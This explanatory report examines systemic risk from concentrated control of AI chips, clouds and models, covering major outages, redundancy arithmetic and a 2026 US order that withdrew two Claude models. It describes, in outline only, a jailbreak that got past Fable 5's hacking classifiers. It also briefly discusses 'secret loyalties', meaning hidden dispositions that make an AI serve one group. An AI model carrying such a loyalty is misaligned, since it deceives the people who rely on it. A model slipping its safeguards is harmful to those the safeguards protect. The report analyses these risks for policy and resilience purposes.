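# Systemic Risk from Centralised Control of AI Development and Deployment

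## What is centralised control of AI, and when is it a systemic risk?

Centralised control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that one body, or a few, can decide how to build an AI system, how to change it, and whether to offer or withdraw it, for everyone who uses it. The body may be a company that trains AI models, a supplier of the computers they run on, or a government. Most current AI products are built on general-purpose models, which are large programs that learn from large amounts of text, images and other data to write, translate, program and answer questions. Few organisations can train the most capable of these, called frontier models, but many people use them. More than a billion people use conversational AI each week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment by a forty-expert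 panel the General Assembly set up in 2025.

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure will harm many parts of a system that society depends on, either by spreading between them or by hitting them at the same time. The term comes from finance, where one bank's collapse can bring down others that lent to it. In AI, the worry is that a single breakdown, order, mistake or abuse at the centre could affect hospitals, banks, schools and government offices on the same day.

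A hospital might use software that drafts discharge letters and sorts incoming referrals by urgency. The software relies on one company's model for both tasks, sending it each document over the internet and showing staff the reply. Neither the hospital nor the firm that sold it the software owns any part of that model. Each reply depends on several layers of equipment, skill and permission, and a different group of organisations controls each layer.

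### Who controls each layer

The bottom layer is the chips, the specialised processors that carry out a model's calculations. Nvidia, an American company, supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and competes with AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Its lead is smaller in China, where Nvidia and Huawei had similar shares of the data-centre chip market in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the most advanced ones. The United Nations panel notes that a small number of countries control critical inputs to the supply chain.

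Few organisations that use AI own such chips. Most rent computing power from cloud companies, which fill data centres with them. Three American firms, Amazon (26%), Microsoft (19%) and Google (16%), took 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 62% a year earlier, so Google gained most of what Amazon and Microsoft lost. These figures cover every kind of business computing. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated, and the concentration is growing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not capture every chip.

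The next layer up is training, the process that turns data and computing power into a model, and no single company dominates it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the computing power of five leading developers in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's share of the five developers' total is about 28%, but the margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead. Epoch AI also notes that the top laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow considerably within a few years.

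Having five competing AI companies provides less safety than the number suggests if they share a hardware supplier, and sometimes that supplier is also a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and a smaller firm, CoreWeave. SpaceX, which trains its own models, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

At the access layer, the hospital's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another over a network. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate by Tully and colleagues that three companies supplied 88% of the business market for such access in late 2025. The provider chooses which version of the model answers, what it costs, which requests it refuses, who may have an account and when an old version stops working. Open-weight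 models are the exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so a hospital with suitable computers could run a copy that the developer cannot withdraw.

Governments can control AI by restricting chip exports, requiring tests before a model goes on sale, or ordering a company to stop offering one. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites the American export controls of 2022 and 2023, which were meant to limit adversaries' access to advanced computing. According to estimates used by the United Nations panel, the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%, so these two governments could regulate about 90% of it. The panel finds that most other states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions.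 These states are subject to top-down governance, in which others make decisions centrally that those below have little power to refuse, change or correct.

### Why control gathered in few hands

Control of AI has become centralised without anyone having to plan it, most obviously because AI is so expensive to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The data centres cost far more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

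Costs of this kind favour companies that are already large. A company pays for training once, can spread the cost over every customer it later gains, and can use those customers' data to train the next model. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave both as reasons why leading companies stay ahead. Chips, good training data and people who know how to use them are also scarce. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) adds that users have grown used to a single assistant that does everything, so a small firm with a better model for one specialised task struggles to get their attention.

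Security concerns also favour centralisation. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A developer that fears theft by criminals or a foreign state has good reason to keep the file in a few well-guarded places and let customers send requests to the model remotely.

Developers may also restrict access to a model for safety reasons, by releasing it in stages, first to a small group, or by offering it only through an API. Bengio and colleagues list both as ways to keep more options open if misuse or unexpected harm appears. A provider that runs the model itself can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair faults for every user at once. It can't do any of this for copies that others have already downloaded. The hospital benefits from this arrangement on most days, since it gets the repairs without doing anything.

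Large companies may not use their control carefully. *Beyond Monoliths* argues that leading developers have an incentive to test too little and under-report risks so they can release sooner. Bengio and colleagues attribute a similar pressure to competition, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Some people conclude from this that companies might take more care if they had fewer competitors.

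### Share, power and dependence

Most of the figures above are shares of sales, machines or computing power. A large share implies a large danger only if two separate conditions also hold.

One kind of control is the power to decide for others, which market share does not measure. Nvidia supplied three-fifths of the equipment, but a data centre that has bought its chips can go on using them whatever Nvidia's managers decide next. Those managers do control who gets the next batch. A regulator has no market share, yet it may be able to stop a model for a whole country. A model provider with 5% of the market has as much say over its own customers as a provider with 50% has over theirs.

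The other is dependence. A service depends heavily on a model when replacing it would take longer than the service can wait, however many suppliers there are. Suppose the hospital's staff can sort referrals by hand for two days before patients come to harm. If the software firm can connect a different company's model in an afternoon, the hospital hardly depends on the first one. If the firm needs three months to check that the replacement does not miss urgent cases, the hospital depends heavily on the first model, even with a dozen rival models on sale. A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops the whole system because nothing can replace it in time.

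Centralised control becomes a systemic risk when it combines a large share, dependent users, and someone with the power to decide for those users. If the share is tiny, the harm is real but local, for example at a single hospital. If users aren't dependent, they leave and the damage stops. If nobody can decide for the users, nobody can impose a harmful decision on them.

Even if thousands of hospitals ran their own copies of one open-weight model, a flaw in it would still affect them all. That is also a systemic risk, but it comes from the hospitals using the same model rather than from central control. Central control changes the form of the risk, because one provider could introduce such a flaw everywhere overnight or remove it just as quickly.

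No single customer is well placed to notice that many others depend on the same model. Each hospital picks the model that seems best, and has no way of knowing that the ambulance service, the pharmacy supplier and the insurer picked it too. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the same problem in British finance, where firms come to share a dependency that they cannot individually see or reduce with their own controls. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among outside suppliers of models and infrastructure as one way AI could threaten the financial system.

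Even the full combination makes disaster possible without showing that it will happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish that the worst outcomes will follow, and that anyone who claims they will has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Its argument also applies to decentralisation, since it is unclear whether anyone can monitor powerful capabilities once they are widely spread.

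### What regulators mean by systemic risk

Financial regulators and the European Union define "systemic risk" differently. In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, gave the G20 governments a definition. They defined systemic risk as a risk that financial services will be disrupted because all or part of the financial system is impaired, with potentially serious damage to the wider economy. To judge which institutions matter most, they proposed looking at size, connections to other institutions, and whether anything else could provide the same service.

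The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

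The financial definition is based on what happens when a service people need stops, while the AI Act's is based on what a model can do. If half of Europe's hospitals relied on a mediocre model well below the Act's threshold, a financial regulator would recognise the problem at once, but the Act's presumption would not apply. Conversely, a frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon fits the Act's definition, but has little to do with the financial one if it has few customers and they could all switch tomorrow. The Act does treat reach as relevant, and 10,000 registered business users in the EU are enough for a presumption of high market impact, but its criteria do not include whether those users could replace the model. For questions about centralised control, replaceability is the part of the financial approach most worth keeping.

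Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise the Act more broadly. They argue that because it classifies risk by how a system is used, scrutiny comes after the main design choices and leaves the concentration of power further up the supply chain underexamined. This criticism fits the rules for particular uses better than the rules for general-purpose models, which bind developers directly. But even those rules address dangerous models, and a well-behaved model can still be a single point of failure.

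The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It warned that a problem with one widely used model could leave finance, healthcare and other critical sectors vulnerable to systemic failure, and found little research on how to predict or prevent this. In the 2026 edition, the "Systemic risks" chapter covers only the labour market and human autonomy, and single points of failure appear instead among the institutional challenges of managing risk.

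Bengio and colleagues write that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. Developers and regulators also struggle to identify every application that uses a given model, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult. Repairing a model after release disrupts the services that run on it.

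### Four routes to harm

Centralised control can do harm by four routes, and the hospital is exposed to all of them.

The first is the failure of a supplier. A fault at a cloud company's data centre makes the model unreachable, and referrals pile up unsorted in this hospital and every other that uses the same service. If the hospital's backup model runs in the same data centre, it loses both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

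The second is withdrawal by an authority. A government orders the company to stop offering the model, or the company decides to retire it or leave the country. Software that depends on the model then suddenly stops working, and engineers cannot fix it because there is no technical fault.

The third route, shared error, is the hardest to notice. The model stays available but gives too little weight to the same rare symptom in every hospital, so a patient turned away by one hospital gets the same wrong answer at the next. The use of one model, or of models that behave alike, by many decision-makers is called monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop.

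The fourth is mistake or abuse by those in charge. Managers at the company might approve a cheaper version of the model that misses more urgent referrals, and it would replace the old one everywhere at once. Or an executive might have the model secretly steer patients towards clinics the executive partly owns. The second case is an example of a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into a system so that it serves one person or group. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats secret loyalties in military systems as one way a small group might seize a state. It also notes that the world is far from that kind of concentration now, since no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and that continued commercial competition could distribute capable AI widely.

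## What happens when a supplier that many depend on fails?

Suppliers of computing services fail fairly often, and usually few people notice. A small fault becomes a wide outage when many services need the same part at the same moment and nothing stops the fault from spreading. This happened in three large failures between July 2024 and November 2025, none of which began with an attack. The companies responsible published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

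### How a local fault spreads

On October 19 and 20, 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage of fourteen and a half hours in its Northern Virginia region, a cluster of data centres. The outage started in DNS, the internet's directory, which turns the name of a service into the addresses of the machines that provide it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly planned which machines should answer requests for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Three copies of a second program applied these plans, each in a separate group of data centres so that the others could carry on if one failed.

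That night one copy ran unusually slowly. While it was still working through an old plan, another copy applied a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy had checked that its plan was current only at the start, so it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB's directory entry blank. Programs could no longer find the database, and the automatic system could not repair the entry. AWS had added the extra copies for safety, but the interaction between them caused the fault.

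Engineers restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted almost twelve more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers also relied on DynamoDB, and it had gradually lost contact with them. When the database came back, this system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts expired before they could finish, and more piled up. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After engineers cleared the backlog, a second one delayed the network settings of newly started servers, and automatic health checks then took working equipment out of service. Programs already running on rented servers kept going, but customers could not reliably start new servers until the afternoon. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and Amazon's own streaming services failed too.

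Keeping database copies in other regions is the clearest example of what contained the damage, because customers who had done so could still reach those copies. But the regions were not fully separate, and some customers elsewhere could not sign in because their sign-in method depended on Virginia. AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the problem, and promised to limit how much equipment one health-check system can remove at once. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that an hours-long failure in the Virginia region four years earlier also began with DNS errors, so customers had some warning about the region.

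A month later the fault was at Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors to speed up traffic and block attacks. Every five minutes, Cloudflare rebuilds a small file used to tell people from automated visitors and sends it to every machine in its network. On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit. The software that read it stopped working instead of ignoring the extra entries, and websites that use Cloudflare showed error pages. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked after nearly six.

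Cloudflare's engineers were making the database change gradually, a standard precaution, but this did little good because each resulting file still went to the whole network. The network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. A size check with a fallback to the previous file would have contained the fault. Cloudflare has since said it will check its own files as strictly as it checks users' input, and add more switches for turning off a feature everywhere. Trying each new file on a few machines first would also limit the damage from a bad one, but it would delay files that the company needs to send out quickly to keep up with attackers.

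CrowdStrike's failure of July 19, 2024, was much harder to undo. The company's security software runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers and receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to an update that required the software to examine 21 pieces of data when it had only 20. Trying to read the missing piece crashed the computer. Earlier tests had not revealed the problem because they accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software never had to read it.

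The faulty update was available for only 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but withdrawing it did not fix machines that had already crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations to be online again. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was still broad because many of those machines ran critical services. TechTarget lists airlines, healthcare organisations and government agencies among the victims.

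These computers had many owners, but that gave no protection against an update that reached them all. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main software, but not on the rapid updates. CrowdStrike now releases rapid updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers decide when to install them.

### Outages of AI providers

Failures like these also affect AI providers. ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring service, reported that the Cloudflare outage hit OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. The website for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had trouble for about three hours. Anthropic attributed this to an outside vendor in its incident log, which is copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025). Someone who switched from ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, to Claude that day could easily have run into the same fault on both.

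AI providers also have many failures of their own. OpenAI reported that a routine operating-system update in June 2025 cut many of its AI servers off from the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed, and the heaviest disruption lasted six hours. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records that one Claude model produced errors on and off for seven and a half hours in March 2026, and that the errors kept returning after engineers thought they had fixed the problem.

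One failure at a supplier often disables several products. On April 20, 2026, users could not load ChatGPT, the programming assistant Codex or the API that other businesses build on, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. The same three products failed together on July 25. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had merged the three into a single platform in May to concentrate its engineers' efforts.

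Estimates of how reliable AI services are depend on which problems are counted. Notebookcheck reported in September 2026 that over ninety days ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%, which means about 8 and 13 hours of downtime respectively. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) found that OpenAI had at least one incident open for 58% of the hours in July, but Pingoru counts incidents of any severity, including billing problems that leave the models working.

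Counts of user complaints have a different weakness, because they can rise when a service gains users. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that the network-testing firm Ookla found 6 days of high disruption across four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day qualified if a service drew more than ten times its own median number of complaints. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, and had drawn almost no complaints in early 2025. A service that gains users that fast would probably exceed the threshold more often even if it failed no more often than before.

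Whether users can switch during an outage depends on how they use AI. Someone using a chat window can open a rival's website in a minute, but the hospital needs a contract with a second provider, code that can send requests to it, and tests showing that the provider's model sorts referrals safely. Without these, people improvise. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and what fallback the organisation planned for next time.

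On September 3, 2026, switching suppliers was difficult even for well-prepared customers, because Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. Claude began to fail at about 13:23 UTC and SpaceXAI's Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT and Codex followed at 14:43. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes, and that all three companies had restored service by 17:07. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident, so Gemini was probably still a usable backup. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for the other three to go down at once.

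### How much a second provider helps

Suppose the hospital's AI provider is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. This is realistic, since Anthropic (2026) reported on June 10, 2026 that its API had been available 99.17% of the time over the previous ninety days. The hospital adds a second provider that is equally unreliable. If the two fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year.

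Now suppose that a fifth of each provider's failures come from a cause they share, such as a network company that both use. The shared cause takes both down 0.2% of the time. Each is also down 0.8% of the time from separate causes, and these failures coincide by chance 0.8% × 0.8% = 0.0064% of the time. Both are therefore down about 0.21% of the time, or 18 hours a year, so the second provider cuts the risk about fivefold.

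Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how often providers are down at the same time. If each of two providers is down for a fraction *p* of the time, and a fraction *β* of that downtime has a shared cause, both are down for about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² of the time. When *p* is small, the first term is usually much larger than the second, and adding more providers does not reduce it.

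| Arrangement | Time with no working provider | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two, nothing shared | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two, a fifth of failures shared | 0.21% | 18 hours |
| Three, a fifth of failures shared by all | 0.20% | 17.5 hours |
| Two, a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% | 9.5 hours |

A third provider saves the hospital about half an hour a year, while halving the shared failures saves more than eight hours. A buyer who can afford only one improvement should therefore look for a backup that shares less with the first provider rather than add a third provider.

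The one-fifth figure is only an illustration, but the September 3 outage gives a rough check on whether providers' outages are plausibly independent. Given the downtime Notebookcheck reported, ChatGPT and Claude would both be down for about 11 minutes a year if their outages were independent. That morning they were both down for at least 34 minutes. This alone proves little, because an average of 11 minutes a year could come from one half-hour overlap every three years. A three-way overlap is much harder to attribute to chance. If Grok is down 1% of the time, all three would be down together for that long about once in 300 years. But this estimate assumes outages are equally likely at every hour, and they may cluster on weekday mornings, when many people are working and engineers are making changes.

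Two of the three outages, SpaceXAI's and Anthropic's, may well have shared a cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) notes that Claude's users received messages that the servers were overloaded, as one would expect if Anthropic had suddenly lost capacity. Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue", and neither company has confirmed the link. OpenAI attributed its failure to a routing error, so ChatGPT may have failed on the same morning by coincidence. Whatever the causes, customers who planned to switch from Claude to ChatGPT could not rely on that plan.

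### What rival providers share

Cloud companies are the most obvious shared layer, since a backup model may run in the same cloud region as the first. The contract with each developer may not show this, so the hospital would have to ask where each model runs and where it would move if that region failed.

A single failure can affect several AI companies at once if they rent chips in the same building or their chips receive the same update. The update that disabled OpenAI's servers in June 2025 affected one company, but if a cloud company sent a similar one to machines it rents to several developers, they could all lose capacity on the same night. A defect in the software that runs one manufacturer's chips could affect even more developers, although none of the outages described here began that way.

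Cloudflare's failure at the network layer showed that models can become unreachable even when they are working normally. The outage also made it harder for customers to change the settings that sent their traffic through Cloudflare. Most of those who were not already logged in to its control panel could not get in for much of the outage, because the login page used Cloudflare's own check against automated visitors.

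Login services are easy to overlook because they do no AI work. Anthropic (2026) recorded two short failures on August 24, 2026, that stopped people from logging in to Claude's website, or to its programming tool, Claude Code, with a subscription. A hospital that uses two AI providers would create the same weakness if its staff signed in to both through one outside service, because a failure there would cut off access to both.

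AI tools also increasingly depend on their customers' other software. From November 12 to 13, 2026, most of Claude's requests to Microsoft 365 failed for over 24 hours because of a fault at Microsoft, according to Anthropic (2026). Claude could still answer questions, but it often could not read users' email or calendars. Another company's assistant would probably have had the same problem, because the email was still at Microsoft. Anthropic also had a separate outage on November 13, when scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and some did not run at all. Nobody may be watching when scheduled tasks fail, so customers may not know to switch to another supplier.

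Backups can also fail because too many people choose the same one. If thousands of organisations leave a failed provider within minutes, the provider they switch to needs enough spare computing power to serve them all. After the Cloudflare failure, returning traffic and a rush of login attempts caused new delays even though the original fault was gone. No provider reported that kind of overload from a rival's customers on September 3, but a hospital that tests its backup when demand is low learns little about how it will perform when everyone needs it.

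### Are large providers more reliable?

Large providers can reasonably reply that a small supplier might fail more often. A big cloud company can afford several data centres, engineers on duty all night and defences against attacks that would overwhelm a hospital's own server. Some evidence supports this. Axios (2025) wrote that services like Cloudflare and AWS do not go down very often. Cloudflare called its November outage its worst since 2019 and said no other outage in those six years had stopped most of its core traffic.

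A supplier's size can also improve security, for the same reason that it spreads faults. CrowdStrike sees attacks on many customers and can send a defence to all of them within minutes. Slower, staged updates reduce the risk of a mass crash, but they leave some customers unprotected against a new attack for longer. The best pace depends on whether a bad update or a fast-moving attacker is more likely to do serious damage, which may differ between a hospital ward and an office.

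A single large provider can be more reliable than many separate systems and still be more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own AI server, and each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the rest. Together they lose about 88,000 hospital-hours a year, but usually only about ten hospitals are down at once, and their neighbours can help. If all 1,000 instead use one provider that is down 0.1% of the time, they lose only about 8,800 hospital-hours, but every outage affects all of them at once, so for nearly nine hours a year no hospital has a working system.

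If harm rises in proportion to the number of hospitals down at once, the large provider is ten times better. If harm rises with the square of that number, so that doubling it quadruples the harm, the separate servers are about nine times better. The two arrangements are roughly equal when doubling the number of hospitals down nearly triples the harm. Harm is probably close to proportional for drafting discharge letters, since most letters can wait. It may rise much faster for emergency referrals, because patients have nowhere else to go.

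Comparing how often large and small suppliers fail would require outage records from both that use the same definition of downtime. Large companies publish more than most. AWS, for example, promises a public account of every outage with broad and significant customer impact, and keeps each account available for at least five years. But judging whether AWS fails less often than the servers its customers would otherwise run would require similar records for those servers. Even good records are little help in estimating the rate of very rare events. One failure in six years, as at Cloudflare, is statistically compatible with a true rate between about one a year and one in two centuries.

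Anthropic's figures suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Over the ninety days to August 26, 2026, the company reported 99.36% availability for Claude's main website and 100% for its separate government service. The same company ran both, so the gap may come from keeping the government service apart from the rest, though the published figures cannot rule out lighter or steadier use as the cause.

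Measuring the shared fraction, *β*, requires the times and causes of failures at several providers and their suppliers. Companies could report this confidentially to a regulator under rules on critical suppliers. Evidence about harm is the hardest to get. It would compare how many operations hospitals cancelled, or how long patients waited, when one hospital in an area lost its systems and when all of them did. If an area-wide outage does much more harm per hospital, a supplier with an excellent average record could still be the worse choice for a whole region.

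## What happens when one authority can withdraw a model?

An AI model can also become unavailable without a technical failure. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that evening, and most customers did not get Fable 5 back until July 1. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market before.

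### The order of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to defend their own systems, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

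Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) for Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

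At 1 p.m. the next day the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

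CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But under the US "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as sending it abroad. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer in California as well as one in Toronto, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocked everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

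More time might not have solved the problem, because many requests come from other companies' software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies may have to control access through internal tools and automated agents as well as personal logins. When the hospital's software sends a referral to a model, nothing in the request shows whether the nurse who will read the answer is a US citizen. The distinction hardly mattered for a hospital in London, where almost all staff were foreign nationals under the order.

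### Was the danger real?

The letter gave no specific reasons, so most of the government's case comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that no other model reached the level Mythos had set, and that anything at or above that level would need to go through the administration first. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and thought it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to do so. An official described hours of talks early on June 12, while Anthropic's side described a sudden ultimatum about a release it had told the government about several times without hearing an objection.

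The jailbreak was probably not the only reason. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. However, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

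Anthropic and the administration had also been fighting since the winter. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, making it the first US business to receive that label. The label kept Anthropic's models out of the military and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity motivated the June order, though his criticism of the order does not depend on that.

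Anthropic's defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's later account added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, according to Fortune (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any normal defender would ask.

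These comparisons are good evidence that this jailbreak was not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about the next one. Only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so a hole in them could matter more than a hole in the safeguards of a less capable model, and an official who hears of a small hole can't be sure a day later that nobody will widen it. But the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had already spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The Amazon report may have justified an urgent check and perhaps a short pause, but no public information explains why the restriction had to last 18 days.

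### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved", yet the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which GovConWire describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones.

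Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned to public use. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the change improved safety only slightly, while ordinary users continue to have more of their harmless requests blocked.

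Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research and work on a shared industry standard. These promises went well beyond the jailbreak, and Anthropic presented them as voluntary and as building on earlier cooperation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

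### How much harm did the withdrawal do?

The harm to most customers was probably small. Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models kept working, and Fable 5 was only three days old, so few organisations depended on it. If the hospital's software was still using Opus 4.8, its staff would have noticed nothing. If the software automatically adopted each new Claude model, it might have stopped working that Friday night, but its engineers could have switched it back to a version they had already tested.

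Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, lost more. Its Canadian developers were using Fable 5 when access ended, and on June 23 it sued the government. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company cannot regain the competitive ground it loses during a suspension. As a litigant's description, this probably overstates the loss. Legion was still building Fable 5 into its products, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Competitors that used Fable 5 lost it the same evening, so Legion could fall behind only those that relied on other models.

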